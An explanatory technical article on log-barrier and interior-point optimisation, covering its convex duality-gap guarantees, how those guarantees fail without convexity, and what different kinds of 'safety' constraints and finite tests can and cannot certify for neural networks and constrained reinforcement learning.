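# Interior-point and barrier methods in neural network training, and whether they can guarantee safety

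## What is a barrier method, and what does it guarantee in convex problems?

An interior-point method minimises a function subject to constraints while searching strictly inside the region that the constraints allow. The classic form, the barrier method, adds to the function a term called the barrier, which grows without limit as the search nears the edge of that region, so the minimiser of the sum always lies strictly inside the region. Solvers such as MOSEK and Gurobi's barrier solver use methods of this kind (lecture notes, *Interior Point Methods*).

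For convex problems (roughly, those in which a search that only goes downhill cannot get stuck short of the best answer), every point the barrier method visits provably satisfies the constraints, and the final loss is provably within a known distance of the lowest loss any allowed point has. A similar proof that a neural network stays within its limits would be useful when training one to drive a car or run a chemical plant. But a neural network's loss is not convex, and training uses noisy estimates, so it matters which part of the proof depends on which assumption.

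### Constraints, convexity and prices

A constrained problem is to minimise a loss f(x) subject to m constraints, each written gᵢ(x) ≤ 0. The variable x is whatever the optimiser can choose, such as the quantities in a production plan or the weights of a neural network. A point is feasible if it satisfies every constraint, and the feasible set is the set of all such points. The slack of a constraint is −gᵢ(x), the amount by which gᵢ(x) can increase before it violates the constraint. A point is strictly feasible if every constraint has positive slack there.

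The running example is minimising x² subject to x ≥ 1. In standard form the constraint is g(x) = 1 − x ≤ 0, and its slack is x − 1. The unconstrained minimum, x = 0, is infeasible, and the best feasible point is x = 1, on the boundary, where the loss is 1.

A set is convex if the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. A function is convex if the chord between any two points of its graph lies on or above the graph. When f and all the gᵢ are convex, the feasible set is convex, and any local minimum over that set is also a global minimum. Stephen Wright (2025) explains in *Optimization in Theory and Practice* that finding the global minimum of a general smooth non-convex function is intractable, while efficient methods exist for most convex problems.

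To prove that a solution is good, one needs a lower bound on what any feasible point could achieve. The Lagrangian supplies it. Give each constraint a price λᵢ ≥ 0, its Lagrange multiplier, and form

L(x, λ) = f(x) + λ₁g₁(x) + … + λₘgₘ(x).

At a feasible x, every added term is zero or negative, so L(x, λ) is at most f(x). Let q(λ) be the lowest value of L over all x, feasible or not. For any non-negative multipliers λ, q(λ) is therefore a lower bound on the best feasible loss, and the duality gap is the current loss minus that bound.

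In the example, L = x² + λ(1 − x). It is lowest at x = λ/2, which gives q(λ) = λ − λ²/4. Setting λ = 1 proves that no feasible point has a loss below 0.75. Setting λ = 2 proves that none has a loss below 1, and since x = 1 achieves exactly that, 1 is the minimum loss. Boyd and Vandenberghe (2004), in the standard textbook *Convex Optimization*, assume convex functions, an optimum that some point attains, and at least one strictly feasible point. Under these assumptions, some λ always gives a lower bound equal to the minimum loss.

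### What each family of methods does to a constraint that holds

Suppose the current x already satisfies a constraint. The main families of constrained optimisation differ in what they do next.

A penalty method adds a term that is zero wherever the constraint holds and grows with the violation, so it affects the search only after the constraint is broken. With the penalty 100 · max(0, 1 − x)² in the example, the minimiser of loss plus penalty is x = 100/101, about 0.990, which slightly violates the constraint x ≥ 1. A heavier penalty moves the minimiser closer to 1, but with this quadratic form it never reaches 1 at any finite weight.

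A primal-dual method adjusts x and the constraints' Lagrange multipliers together. A constraint's multiplier rises while x violates the constraint and falls while there is slack, though never below zero. A satisfied constraint therefore keeps pushing on x until its multiplier reaches zero. At the optimum, any constraint with slack has a multiplier of exactly zero, a condition that Forsgren, Gill and Wright (2002) call complementarity in *Interior Methods for Nonlinear Optimization*. Until the multipliers settle, x can violate constraints.

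A barrier method pushes all the time. With the log barrier, the term it adds for each constraint is −μ log(−gᵢ(x)), where the barrier weight μ > 0 sets the strength. In the running example the resulting force away from the edge is μ divided by the slack: μ at a slack of 1, and 100μ at a slack of 0.01. Shanno (2012), in *Who Invented the Interior-Point Method?*, likes the comparison with an invisible fence for dogs, where the shock gets stronger the closer the dog comes to the edge of the yard. The price of this vigilance is that the log barrier is useless once a constraint is broken, because the logarithm of a negative number does not exist. (Some methods for neural networks use a relaxed barrier, which continues the curve as a straight line, to get around this.)

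Most modern interior-point solvers use "primal-dual interior-point methods", which combine the barrier idea with explicit updates of the dual variables. Boyd and Vandenberghe note that these methods are more efficient when a user needs high accuracy, and that they can start from infeasible points. The plain barrier method guarantees that every iterate is feasible, but not every method called "interior-point" does.

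### The barrier method, step by step

The barrier method needs a strictly feasible starting point, and the search for one is called phase I. Phase I minimises an extra variable s subject to gᵢ(x) ≤ s for every i. This problem is easy to start, since any x will do together with any s larger than the largest gᵢ(x). Once s falls below zero, x is strictly feasible and phase I can stop. If a lower bound shows that s must stay above zero, the original constraints contradict one another and no feasible point exists. If the best s is exactly zero, a feasible point may exist, but at least one constraint must hold with equality there, and a numerical solver cannot determine whether the original constraints are feasible.

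Boyd and Vandenberghe tried phase I on a family of problems with 50 linear inequalities in 20 unknowns. It took around 25 Newton steps to find a strictly feasible point when the inequalities left a reasonable margin, and around 35 to prove that none existed when they clearly clashed. The number of steps rose as the margin shrank towards zero. Shanno recalls that for the early barrier codes, finding a feasible starting point was often as difficult as solving the optimisation problem itself.

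With a starting point in hand, the method fixes a fairly large μ and minimises

f(x) − μ[log(−g₁(x)) + … + log(−gₘ(x))].

The algorithm does this with Newton's method, which computes the gradient and the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) at the current point, fits a quadratic function to them, and takes the minimum of that quadratic as the candidate for the next point. A line search then checks that the candidate is strictly feasible and lowers the sum by enough. If it fails either check, the algorithm shortens the step and checks again.

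Next the method lowers μ, typically dividing it by 10 or 20, and minimises again from the solution it has just found, which is a good starting point for the new, slightly harder problem. It repeats this until μ is small enough. Boyd and Vandenberghe report that people rarely if ever start with μ at its tiny final value, because the barrier's curvature changes very fast close to the edge and the fitted quadratic approximates it poorly there.

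The line search keeps the iterates feasible by shortening Newton steps that would leave the feasible set. In the running example, the minimiser for μ = 1 is x = 1.366. If we lower μ to 0.1 and take a full Newton step from there, we get x = 0.471, far outside the feasible set. Halving the step gives 0.918, still outside. Halving it again gives 1.142, which is feasible and much better than the starting point.

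As μ falls, the minimisers trace a smooth curve through the interior called the central path. When μ is large, the barrier dominates and the path lies deep inside the feasible set, if the set is bounded. As μ goes to zero, the path approaches the optimum. The method follows the path only approximately, since the path is just a means of reaching the optimum.

### Why m constraints leave a gap of at most mμ

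Let x(μ) be the minimiser for a given μ. The gradient of loss plus barrier is zero there:

∇f(x(μ)) + Σᵢ [μ / (−gᵢ(x(μ)))] ∇gᵢ(x(μ)) = 0.

Each bracket is μ divided by a slack, so it is positive. If we call it λᵢ and use it as the Lagrange multiplier for constraint i, the equation becomes the condition that the gradient of the Lagrangian L(x, λ) is zero at x(μ).

Here convexity comes in. L is a sum of convex functions with non-negative weights, so it is convex in x, and a convex function takes its lowest value wherever its gradient vanishes. So x(μ) minimises L over all x, and q(λ) is simply the value of L at that point:

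q(λ) = f(x(μ)) + Σᵢ λᵢ gᵢ(x(μ)) = f(x(μ)) − mμ.

The last step holds because each of the m products of λᵢ and its slack equals μ. Since q(λ) cannot exceed the best feasible loss, the loss at x(μ) is at most mμ above that best loss. A user who wants an error below ε can stop when mμ < ε.

The minimiser also gives the Lagrange multipliers, which serve as a certificate. Anyone can plug them into the Lagrangian, compute the lower bound and confirm the claim without trusting the solver. At a true optimum with the right multipliers, each multiplier times its constraint's slack is zero. On the central path that product is μ for every constraint, so points on the path satisfy the optimality conditions approximately, with an error that goes to zero with μ.

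For the running example the sum to minimise is x² − μ log(x − 1). Setting its derivative to zero gives 2x = μ/(x − 1), or 2x² − 2x − μ = 0, and the root on the feasible side is

x(μ) = (1 + √(1 + 2μ)) / 2.

There is one constraint, so the bound on the excess loss is μ itself.

| μ | minimiser x(μ) | loss x² | excess over the true optimum of 1 | bound mμ | price λ | proven lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
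| 1 | 1.366 | 1.866 | 0.866 | 1 | 2.732 | 0.866 |
| 0.1 | 1.048 | 1.0977 | 0.0977 | 0.1 | 2.095 | 0.9977 |
| 0.01 | 1.005 | 1.00998 | 0.00998 | 0.01 | 2.010 | 0.99998 |

The bound holds in every row and gets tighter as μ falls. At μ = 0.01, the true excess is more than 99% of the permitted excess. The multiplier approaches 2, the value that closed the duality gap earlier. Even if the optimum of 1 were unknown, the last row would show that it lies between 0.99998 and 1.00998. All three minimisers are strictly feasible, with slacks of 0.366, 0.048 and 0.005.

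### How many Newton steps it takes

The bound mμ does not measure the computation required. If μ drops by a factor of κ in each round, the gap shrinks by the same factor, so the number of rounds is easy to count. But each round may get harder as μ falls and the solution moves into the region where the barrier curves most sharply.

Self-concordance rules this out. A convex function h of one variable is self-concordant if |h‴| ≤ 2(h″)^(3/2), and a function of many variables is self-concordant if this holds along every straight line. The curvature may be very large, but it cannot change too fast relative to its own size. Newton's method needs this property because it relies on the curvature staying roughly the same over one step. The function −log x satisfies the condition with equality, because its second derivative is 1/x² and its third is −2/x³.

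Boyd and Vandenberghe use this condition to derive an upper bound on the number of Newton steps in one round, m(κ − 1 − log κ)/γ + c, where γ depends only on the line search settings and c is about 6. The bound does not depend on the number of unknowns or on μ, so it is the same for late rounds as for early ones. With κ = 1 + 1/√m, the bound on the total number of steps grows in proportion to √m times the logarithm of the required reduction in the gap.

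As a forecast the ceiling is very pessimistic. For 100 constraints and a gap that must shrink by a factor of 100,000, its best value is about 8,000 steps. In an actual run on a linear problem with 100 inequalities and 50 unknowns, Boyd and Vandenberghe needed between 35 and 40 steps to bring the gap from 100 to below one millionth, with κ at 50 or 150. Over 2,000 random linear problems, a hundredfold increase in size raised the average count only from about 21 to about 27. (Each step gets dearer as the problem grows, of course.)

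The theory extends beyond the log barrier to any self-concordant barrier. Each has a parameter ν, equal to m for the log barrier of m linear constraints, and *Lectures on optimization* (2026) gives the iteration count as √ν times a logarithm of the accuracy. *New complexity bounds for primal-dual interior-point algorithms in conic optimization* (Dahl, Tunçel and Vandenberghe, 2025) sharpens a key quantity in the analysis of primal-dual methods, but the resulting count is still of the order of √ν ln(1/ε).

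Linear and quadratic problems meet the self-concordance condition without reformulation. Others must be reformulated first, and some may have no convenient reformulation available. The barrier method often works on them anyway, but the guaranteed bound on the number of steps is much worse. *An adaptive interior-point method with backtracking line search for convex constrained optimization* (2026) gives the first worst-case bound for a regularised Newton method with line search on log barriers, of order ε^(−2/3) up to logarithmic factors. For an accuracy of one millionth, ε^(−2/3) is 10,000, while ln(1/ε) is about 14. These are not step counts, because the constants differ, but they show how much faster ε^(−2/3) grows as ε shrinks.

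### How the theory came together

The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch proposed a logarithmic barrier in an unpublished 1955 memorandum. Anthony Fiacco and Garth McCormick developed the idea into a theory for general nonlinear problems in a 1968 book, and Shanno credits them with the invention. *KKT Conditions, First-Order and Second-Order Optimization, and Distributed Optimization* (Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues, 2021) instead credits I. I. Dikin, who in 1967 published a method for linear and quadratic problems that also moves through the interior of the feasible region, by rescaling the space around the current point.

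Then the field lost interest. Around 1970 two researchers showed independently that the Hessian of the barrier function becomes nearly singular as the solution approaches, and people feared that the computed Newton steps would be worthless. By the early 1980s, Margaret Wright (2005), in *The interior-point revolution in optimization*, recalls, almost everyone regarded barrier methods as a closed chapter. (The fear was largely mistaken. Forsgren and colleagues report that this ill-conditioning does no harm in nearly all practical circumstances, and that the classical methods are inefficient for other reasons.)

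Narendra Karmarkar of Bell Labs revived interest in interior methods in 1984 with one for linear problems whose running time grows only polynomially with problem size. He claimed it ran 50 times faster than the simplex method, the standard tool since 1947. A year later, Margaret Wright presented joint work showing that Karmarkar's algorithm was a special case of the old log barrier method. AT&T nevertheless obtained a patent in 1988 and for a time told competitors that it covered interior-point methods in general, although Fiacco and McCormick's book already had a chapter on them.

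Between 1988 and 1994, Yurii Nesterov and Arkadi Nemirovski developed the theory of self-concordant barriers, which extended polynomial-time guarantees from linear problems to a wide range of convex ones.

### Neural network training, and what the convex proof assumes

Training a neural network is also minimisation, with the network's weights as the unknowns and its average error over a large set of examples as the loss. But the barrier method requires far too much computation at the scale of neural networks. Solving the linear equations for one Newton step takes on the order of n³ operations for n unknowns, so a network with a million weights, small by current standards, would need about 10¹⁸ operations per step and storage for a Hessian with 10¹² entries. Ghojogh and colleagues suggest that the computation needed for second derivatives may be why most machine learning does without them.

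Neural networks are usually trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which goes back to Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro in 1951. Each step draws a small random batch of examples, computes the gradient of the loss on that batch by backpropagation (the chain rule, applied layer by layer), and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. The length of the move depends on a setting called the learning rate. The batch gradient equals the true gradient on average, but any single batch gradient may be far from it. Plain SGD does not use a Hessian or a line search, and it does not check whether the new weights satisfy any constraints.

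Set against that procedure, the convex proof assumes a good deal:

- The loss and the constraints are convex functions that the user knows from the inside. Without convexity, the vanishing gradient of the Lagrangian identifies only a KKT point, which may be far from the best, and the bound mμ no longer follows. The need for inside knowledge is a separate matter. Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026), in *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, stress that building a good self-concordant barrier takes access to the problem's internal structure, beyond a routine that returns values and gradients. A limit on how often a robot falls over, which engineers can only estimate by running the robot, offers no such access.
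- The solver computes values, gradients and Hessians exactly, and carries each minimisation (nearly) to its end. If it stops early, the prices μ/slack may fail to prove any lower bound. A correction repairs them, but only close to the central path.
- A strictly feasible starting point exists and the solver has found it. Constraints that can only just hold, with no room to spare, leave the barrier method nowhere to begin.
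- The solver checks every step and shortens it until the new point is strictly feasible. The feasibility of the points along the way rests on this check, together with exact constraint values and a feasible start; convexity plays no part in it.

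## What would it mean to guarantee that a trained network is safe?

A production plan x that satisfies g(x) ≤ 0 stays within its limits. When x is the weights of a neural network, what g(x) ≤ 0 implies about the network's behavior depends on the choice of g. For example, two engineers can each prove g(x) ≤ 0 for the same self-driving car, and might both call it "guaranteed safe", when one has bounded its average number of crashes on simulated roads and the other has ruled out a crash on any road in a stated set.

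### On average, with high probability, or on every input

Let z be an input from some distribution D, and let the cost c(x, z) ≥ 0 measure how badly a network with weights x behaves on z. At least three constraints can carry the label "safe":

- An average constraint, E[c(x, z)] ≤ d, limits the mean cost over D.
- A chance constraint, P[c(x, z) > b] ≤ δ, limits how often the cost exceeds b.
- An every-input constraint, c(x, z) ≤ b for all z in a set Z, allows no exceptions inside Z.

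All of them fit the form g(x) ≤ 0. For the average constraint, g(x) is E[c(x, z)] − d, and for the every-input constraint, it is the largest cost anywhere in Z, minus b.

Suppose a network incurs a cost of 50 on one run in a thousand and zero otherwise. Its average cost is 0.05, which meets a limit of 0.1. If a cost of 50 represents a fatal crash, a fleet that makes 100,000 trips a day will have about 100 fatal crashes a day and still meet the limit. A chance constraint with b = 1 and δ = 0.0001 would rule this network out.

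A limit on the average cost also limits how often disasters happen. Because costs are never negative, an average of at most d means that the probability of a cost of a or more is at most d/a (Markov's inequality). With a limit of 0.1, the probability of a cost of 50 or more is at most 1 in 500 per run, which may be fine for a robot that sorts parcels.

Dhillon, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *L3Ms*, write out the same three forms for language models. A chance constraint is an average constraint on a cost that equals 1 when c exceeds b and 0 otherwise. An every-input constraint implies the average constraint with d = b, but the reverse does not hold. They train with average constraints because the every-input constraint is difficult to achieve in practice, especially when the data distribution is unknown.

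### One output, or a whole course of action

A robot makes hundreds of decisions in a row, and each one changes the situation it faces next. The usual model for this is the constrained Markov decision process, or constrained MDP. At time t the agent is in a state sₜ and its policy picks an action aₜ. The environment then moves to a new state at random, with probabilities that depend only on sₜ and aₜ. Each step brings a reward r and a cost c, and training looks for weights x that

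maximise E[Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d.

The sums run over a whole episode, and d is the cost limit. Many papers also discount later steps. The constraint covers every step of an episode, but it limits only the average cost over episodes.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, checked how much this average conceals on standard benchmark tasks, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps and a limit of 25. They measured the conditional value at risk, which is the mean cost of the worst fraction α of episodes:

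CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1,

where C is the cost of an episode and F⁻¹(u) is the cost that a fraction u of episodes do not exceed. With α = 0.1 and 100 test episodes, this is the mean of the ten costliest. Across five standard algorithms and three navigation tasks, it came to between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of these policies broke the average limit as well, so they don't show an average hiding anything. The clearest case of concealment is constrained policy optimization (CPO) on one task, with a mean cost of 19, inside the limit, and a worst tenth that averaged 139.

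CVaR is also an average, but over only the worst runs. For the network with one disaster in a thousand runs, the mean cost over the worst tenth is only 0.5, because 99 out of every 100 of those runs have zero cost.

A per-step constraint is also much weaker than a whole-episode constraint. Let U be the set of unsafe states. The per-step constraint requires P[sₜ ∈ U] ≤ δ for each t, while the whole-episode constraint requires P[sₜ ∈ U for some t] ≤ δ. If each of 1,000 steps has an independent 0.1% chance of being unsafe, about 63% of episodes contain at least one unsafe step.

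By the union bound, the probability that an episode contains at least one unsafe step is at most the sum of the per-step probabilities, which equals the expected number of unsafe steps. Keeping that number below 0.01 therefore keeps the risk per episode below 1%. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) uses this to show that a limit on cumulative cost can stand in for a whole-episode constraint. The limit is stricter than necessary, especially when unsafe steps cluster in the same episodes. For example, a policy that fails in one episode in a thousand, but then stays unsafe for 500 steps, easily meets the 1% requirement, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5, fifty times the limit.

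Practitioners may accept that drawback because the cumulative form is easier to train. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) developed theory for whole-episode constraints but trained their humanoid robot and drone with a smoothed cumulative cost. Using the whole-episode constraint directly tended to stall learning, possibly because a single yes or no per episode gives the optimiser so little information.

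### At the end of training, or at every step of it

Training produces a sequence of weights x₀, x₁, …, x_K. A guarantee can require g(x_K) ≤ 0, so that the final network is feasible, or g(xₖ) ≤ 0 at every k, which is a safe-training guarantee. Many theorems instead bound the average of g(xₖ) over the sequence, which ensures neither. A run that alternates between exceeding the limit by 10 and staying 10 below it has an average g of zero, although half its networks break the limit.

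*A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2025) compares seven policy gradient algorithms, which use sampled episodes to estimate how to change the weights. Five bound only the average violation, and one has a guarantee for the last policy. Only the seventh, a log barrier method, has a guarantee for every policy during training, which holds with high probability.

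Whether this matters depends on where training happens. In a simulator a bad intermediate policy hurts nobody. Wachi and colleagues point to medical treatment and planetary exploration as cases where the agent has to be safe while it is still learning. (Learning from recorded data avoids the issue during training, because the agent doesn't act in the world at all until someone deploys it.)

"With high probability" also changes its meaning here. A typical safe-training theorem has the form

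P[g(xₖ) ≤ 0 for all k] ≥ 1 − β,

where the probability is over the luck of the training run, and g may itself contain an average over episodes. With β = 0.01, it promises that in 99 out of 100 training runs, every policy tried has an expected cost within the limit. It does not promise that 99 out of 100 episodes are safe. The confidence also wears away as training gets longer: in the theorem of Mestres and colleagues, the allowance for error grows in proportion to the number of updates. For 99% confidence over 1,000 updates, each update needs 99.999%.

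### What a finite test supports

Nobody can compute an average over D exactly. Training works with a finite sample z₁, …, z_N and can at best enforce

(1/N) Σⱼ c(x, zⱼ) ≤ d.

The optimiser fitted the weights x to these inputs, so a low loss on them is weak evidence of a low loss on new ones. To measure how the network performs on new data, a tester has to freeze the weights and draw fresh inputs.

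Suppose the network then passes n independent trials without a violation. If its true failure probability is p, a clean record has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) works out that pushing the bound below 0.1% takes 2,995 clean trials. So 3,000 clean trials remain compatible with a failure rate of about 0.1%, which over a million uses means about 1,000 failures. Medical researchers call the approximation the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding from zero recorded events that a drug does not cause the suspected harm.

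Larger tests help only in proportion. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, ran one simulated robot for 10,000 episodes without a single breach of its cost budget, and could certify a breach rate of at most 0.04%. (This is a little above 3/n because they wanted bounds that hold for nine noise settings at once.)

Average costs are harder to certify than failure rates, because one rare event can dominate the mean. For the network that has a disaster once in a thousand runs, a tester who tries 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of seeing no cost. GS and colleagues had a similar difficulty with rewards. In one setting the mean reward over 10,000 episodes was 26, but they could prove only that the true mean was at least −274, because they had to allow for unseen episodes with rewards at the bottom of the possible range.

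These bounds require independent trials, but real test sets often consist of variations on a few templates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the standard correction. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 within each template, the effective sample shrinks by a factor of 3.4, so 3,000 prompts carry roughly as much information as 880 independent ones. The bounds also require the tester to fix n in advance, and a tester who instead stops at a convenient moment needs a different calculation.

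Testing can also miss rare failures that appear at the scale of deployment. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*) observe that evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models answer billions a day. If query i fails with probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one failure in n queries is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). A 3,000-query test would miss a one-in-a-million failure 99.7% of the time, yet that failure would occur about 1,000 times in a billion queries.

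### New distributions and adversaries

All of this assumes that the test inputs and the later inputs come from the same distribution. Without that assumption, a test with no failures implies no bound on the failure rate on later inputs. Kaur shows this with a case where all the failures lie in a region that almost no test inputs fall in but almost all later inputs do.

Extending a safety bound to new conditions requires an assumption about how behaviour changes with conditions. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that the environment's dynamics and costs change at a limited rate as conditions shift. The probability of an unsafe state is then at most α + L · Δ, where α is the probability before the shift, Δ is the size of the shift and L is the sensitivity to it. Relying on this bound requires knowing L for conditions that nobody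 has tested.

In practice, the shifts can lead to safety violations. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight safe-learning algorithms on simulated diabetes care, and policies that did well on the training patients frequently violated safety margins on new ones. In a driving task, GS and colleagues added random noise to the observations of a policy that had exceeded its cost budget in 3.7% of episodes. At the highest noise level, it exceeded the budget in 20%.

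A small δ under random noise offers no protection against an adversary who finds the one input in a thousand that causes a disaster, because the adversary can use it every time. Safety against an adversary must therefore hold for every allowed perturbation, not just with high probability. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2022) requires that the agent never enter U for any sequence of perturbations with ‖vₜ‖ ≤ ε, where vₜ is the change that the adversary makes to the observation at time t. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) shows that even optimal solutions to the original constrained problem are vulnerable to such attacks. An every-input guarantee covers an adversary only if the adversary's inputs stay inside Z.

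### The measured cost and the real harm

A constraint limits only g, the quantity someone chose to measure. In the locomotion tasks that Tetteh and Fleming used, a step counts as 1 if the robot moves faster than a threshold and 0 otherwise, and the limit is 25. Twenty-five steps slightly above the threshold therefore count the same as twenty-five steps at double the speed, and both are allowed. Even a correct proof that a policy stays within this limit would not show whether the policy is harmless or wrecks the robot.

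A policy can also have a low cost because it fails at its task. When GS and colleagues added the same noise to a different driving policy, the share of episodes over budget fell from 19.5% to 13.8%, but the share in which the policy failed its task rose from zero to 81%. They therefore count an episode as a failure if it either misses the goal or exceeds the budget. They also keep the vendor's cost function separate from the client's, because the vendor may have trained the policy to limit a cost that leaves out what the client cares about.

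For language models, the measured quantity is usually a label. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) defines harm through an "oracle" that marks each output as harmful or harmless. The oracle can be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. If it is a word list, the bound applies only to how often the model produces those words, and dangerous instructions that avoid them count as harmless.

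If g is a learned estimate ĝ of the true constraint, the guarantee applies only to ĝ. If ĝ is known never to be off by more than e, requiring ĝ(x) ≤ −e ensures that the true constraint holds too. But such an error bound usually comes from data about past behaviour, while the optimiser searches for new weights that make ĝ low, including weights for which ĝ is wrongly low. A log barrier doesn't prevent this, because its strength depends on the estimated slack, −ĝ(x), so it pushes only weakly where ĝ greatly overestimates the slack. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) describes one source of such errors, a standard model of human preferences that underestimates expected costs when a few outcomes are very costly, which makes the policies trained on it too aggressive.

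In the table, c and U stand for what someone measures. The difference between those measurements and real harm applies in addition to every entry in the last column.

| Guarantee | Formula | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Average | E[c(x, z)] ≤ d | Rare runs with very high cost |
| Chance | P[c(x, z) > b] ≤ δ | A fraction δ of runs fail, however badly |
| Every-input | c(x, z) ≤ b for all z in Z | Failures on inputs outside Z |
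| Constrained MDP | E[Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d | Some episodes far over the limit |
| Whole-episode | P[sₜ ∈ U for some t] ≤ δ | A fraction δ of episodes become unsafe |
| Adversarial | sₜ ∉ U for all t, whenever ‖vₜ‖ ≤ ε | Failures under larger or different attacks |
| Safe-training | g(xₖ) ≤ 0 for every k, usually with high probability | Whatever g allows, and an unlucky training run |
| Clean test of n trials | p ≤ about 3/n, at 95% confidence | Rarer failures, and any failure rate on a new distribution |

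## What is left of the guarantee when the problem is not convex?

In a convex problem, the barrier method finds a strictly feasible starting point if there is one, keeps every later point feasible, and provably ends with a loss close to the best possible. Without convexity, the guarantee about the loss is the first to fail, even if every calculation is exact. A run loses feasibility for other reasons: steps that are too long, a bad starting point, or a misjudged constraint.

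### A path that ends at the wrong point

The weights of a neural network multiply one another, which is enough to make its loss and its constraints non-convex. A very small case is a network with two layers that share a single weight x, so that for an input z it outputs x · x · z = x²z. Suppose the output for z = 1 must be at least 1, and training should keep the weight close to 2 (perhaps its value in an earlier version of the network). The problem is then to

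minimise (x − 2)² subject to x² ≥ 1,

with g(x) = 1 − x² in standard form. The feasible weights form two separate pieces, x ≤ −1 and x ≥ 1, with a forbidden gap between them. The best point is x = 2, where the loss is 0.

Now start the barrier method at x = −2, which is strictly feasible with a slack of 3. For each μ, the sum (x − 2)² − μ log(x² − 1) has two minimisers, one in each piece, and a method that starts on the left and takes short steps follows the left one:

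| μ | minimiser x(μ) | loss | price λ | "lower bound" from the convex formula | true best loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.170 | 10.05 | 2.71 | 9.05 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −1.017 | 9.10 | 2.97 | 9.00 | 0 |
| 0.01 | −1.002 | 9.01 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 0 |

Every point on this path is feasible, but the path ends at x = −1 with a loss of 9, and the bound mμ is false in every row. According to the bound, the loss in the last row should be within 0.01 of the best, but it is 9.01 above the best.

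The proof fails at the step that used convexity. With λ = 3, the Lagrangian is (x − 2)² + 3(1 − x²) = −2x² − 4x + 7. Its slope is zero at x = −1, as required, but the curve bends downwards, so this point is a maximum. The Lagrangian falls without limit on either side, so the lower bound q(3) is minus infinity. Anyone who minimises the Lagrangian will therefore see that the certificate proves nothing. Nobody can do that check for a real network, because minimising the Lagrangian over all weights is as hard as training to a global optimum.

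### Steps that are too long, and constraints that are misjudged

At x = −2 with μ = 1, the gradient of loss plus barrier is −6.67. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 moves x to −1.33, which is feasible. A learning rate of 0.2 moves it to −0.67, inside the forbidden gap, where the slack is −0.56 and its logarithm is undefined. A program that computes only the gradient may not detect this, because the formula for the barrier's gradient still returns a finite number there. But the barrier now pushes x towards the middle of the gap.

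With a learning rate of 0.5, the step lands at 1.33, on the far side of the gap. This point is feasible and has a much lower loss, so a line search that tests only the new point would accept it, and the run could then reach x = 2. Such jumps can't happen in a convex problem, because a convex feasible set has no gaps.

With continuous constraints, a short enough step from a strictly feasible point always stays feasible, but how short it must be depends on the distance to the boundary. Hinder and Ye (2018), in *Worst-case iteration bounds for log barrier methods for problems with nonconvex constraints*, show that a fixed step length can be very slow even on the linear problem of minimising x between 0 and 2. A step that is safe near the boundary is so small that the number of steps from the middle can grow in proportion to μ · exp(1/μ), where μ is the barrier parameter. With steps that adapt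 to the slack, their bound grows as μ⁻³. At μ = 0.05, these expressions are about 24 million and 8,000, before constants.

All of this assumes that the optimiser knows the slack. An estimate from samples can let a violation pass or exclude good points. In *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021) construct a problem with two candidate models, both truly feasible, with losses of 1/16 and 1/8. The better model meets its two constraints with zero slack, so any sampling error, however small, makes it appear to violate one of them. Solving the sampled problem therefore picks the worse model with probability 1, however much data is collected. Relaxing the constraints slightly would readmit the better model, but might also admit models that violate the true constraints.

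### Finding a feasible start

Phase I minimises the constraint violation, and without convexity this search can also stop at a local minimum that still violates the constraint. For example, suppose the constraint is x³ − 3x + 3 ≤ 0 and the search starts at x = 2. Descent leads to x = 1, where the left-hand side is 1 and any small move increases it. Yet x = −3 is feasible, since the left-hand side there is −15. So if a search for feasible weights fails, the requirement may still be achievable.

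Many solvers avoid a separate phase I by giving each constraint its own slack variable w. They keep w positive but require it to equal the true slack, −g(x), only at the end. Wächter and Biegler (2000), in *Failure of global convergence for a class of interior point methods*, found a tiny problem on which a class of such methods fails. Benson, Shanno and Vanderbei (2000), in *Interior-Point Methods for Nonconvex Nonlinear Programming*, worked through one form of it, which is to minimise x subject to x² ≥ 1 and x ≥ 1, starting at x = −2. The answer is x = 1, but an earlier version of their solver LOQO got stuck at x = −1.127 after ten iterations, with both slack variables below one billionth.

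The cause is a conflict between the straight-line approximations that Newton's method makes. For a move of length Δ from x = −2, the approximation to x² − 1 is 3 − 4Δ, so the first constraint seems to require Δ ≤ 0.75, while the second requires Δ ≥ 3. The same kind of conflict arises at every negative x. Each full step would therefore make some slack variable negative, so the solver cuts the step short. The slack variables shrink towards zero, which forces later steps to be shorter still, and the solver stalls. Wächter and Biegler proved that the limit points of such runs can be neither feasible nor stationary for the constraint violation, which means that moving x or the slack variables could still reduce the violation.

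There are several remedies:

- Benson and colleagues reset very small slack variables to a larger value. With this change LOQO solved the problem in 21 iterations.
- The widely used solver IPOPT switches to a separate "feasibility restoration" phase when its main phase fails, and other solvers add a penalty for violations.
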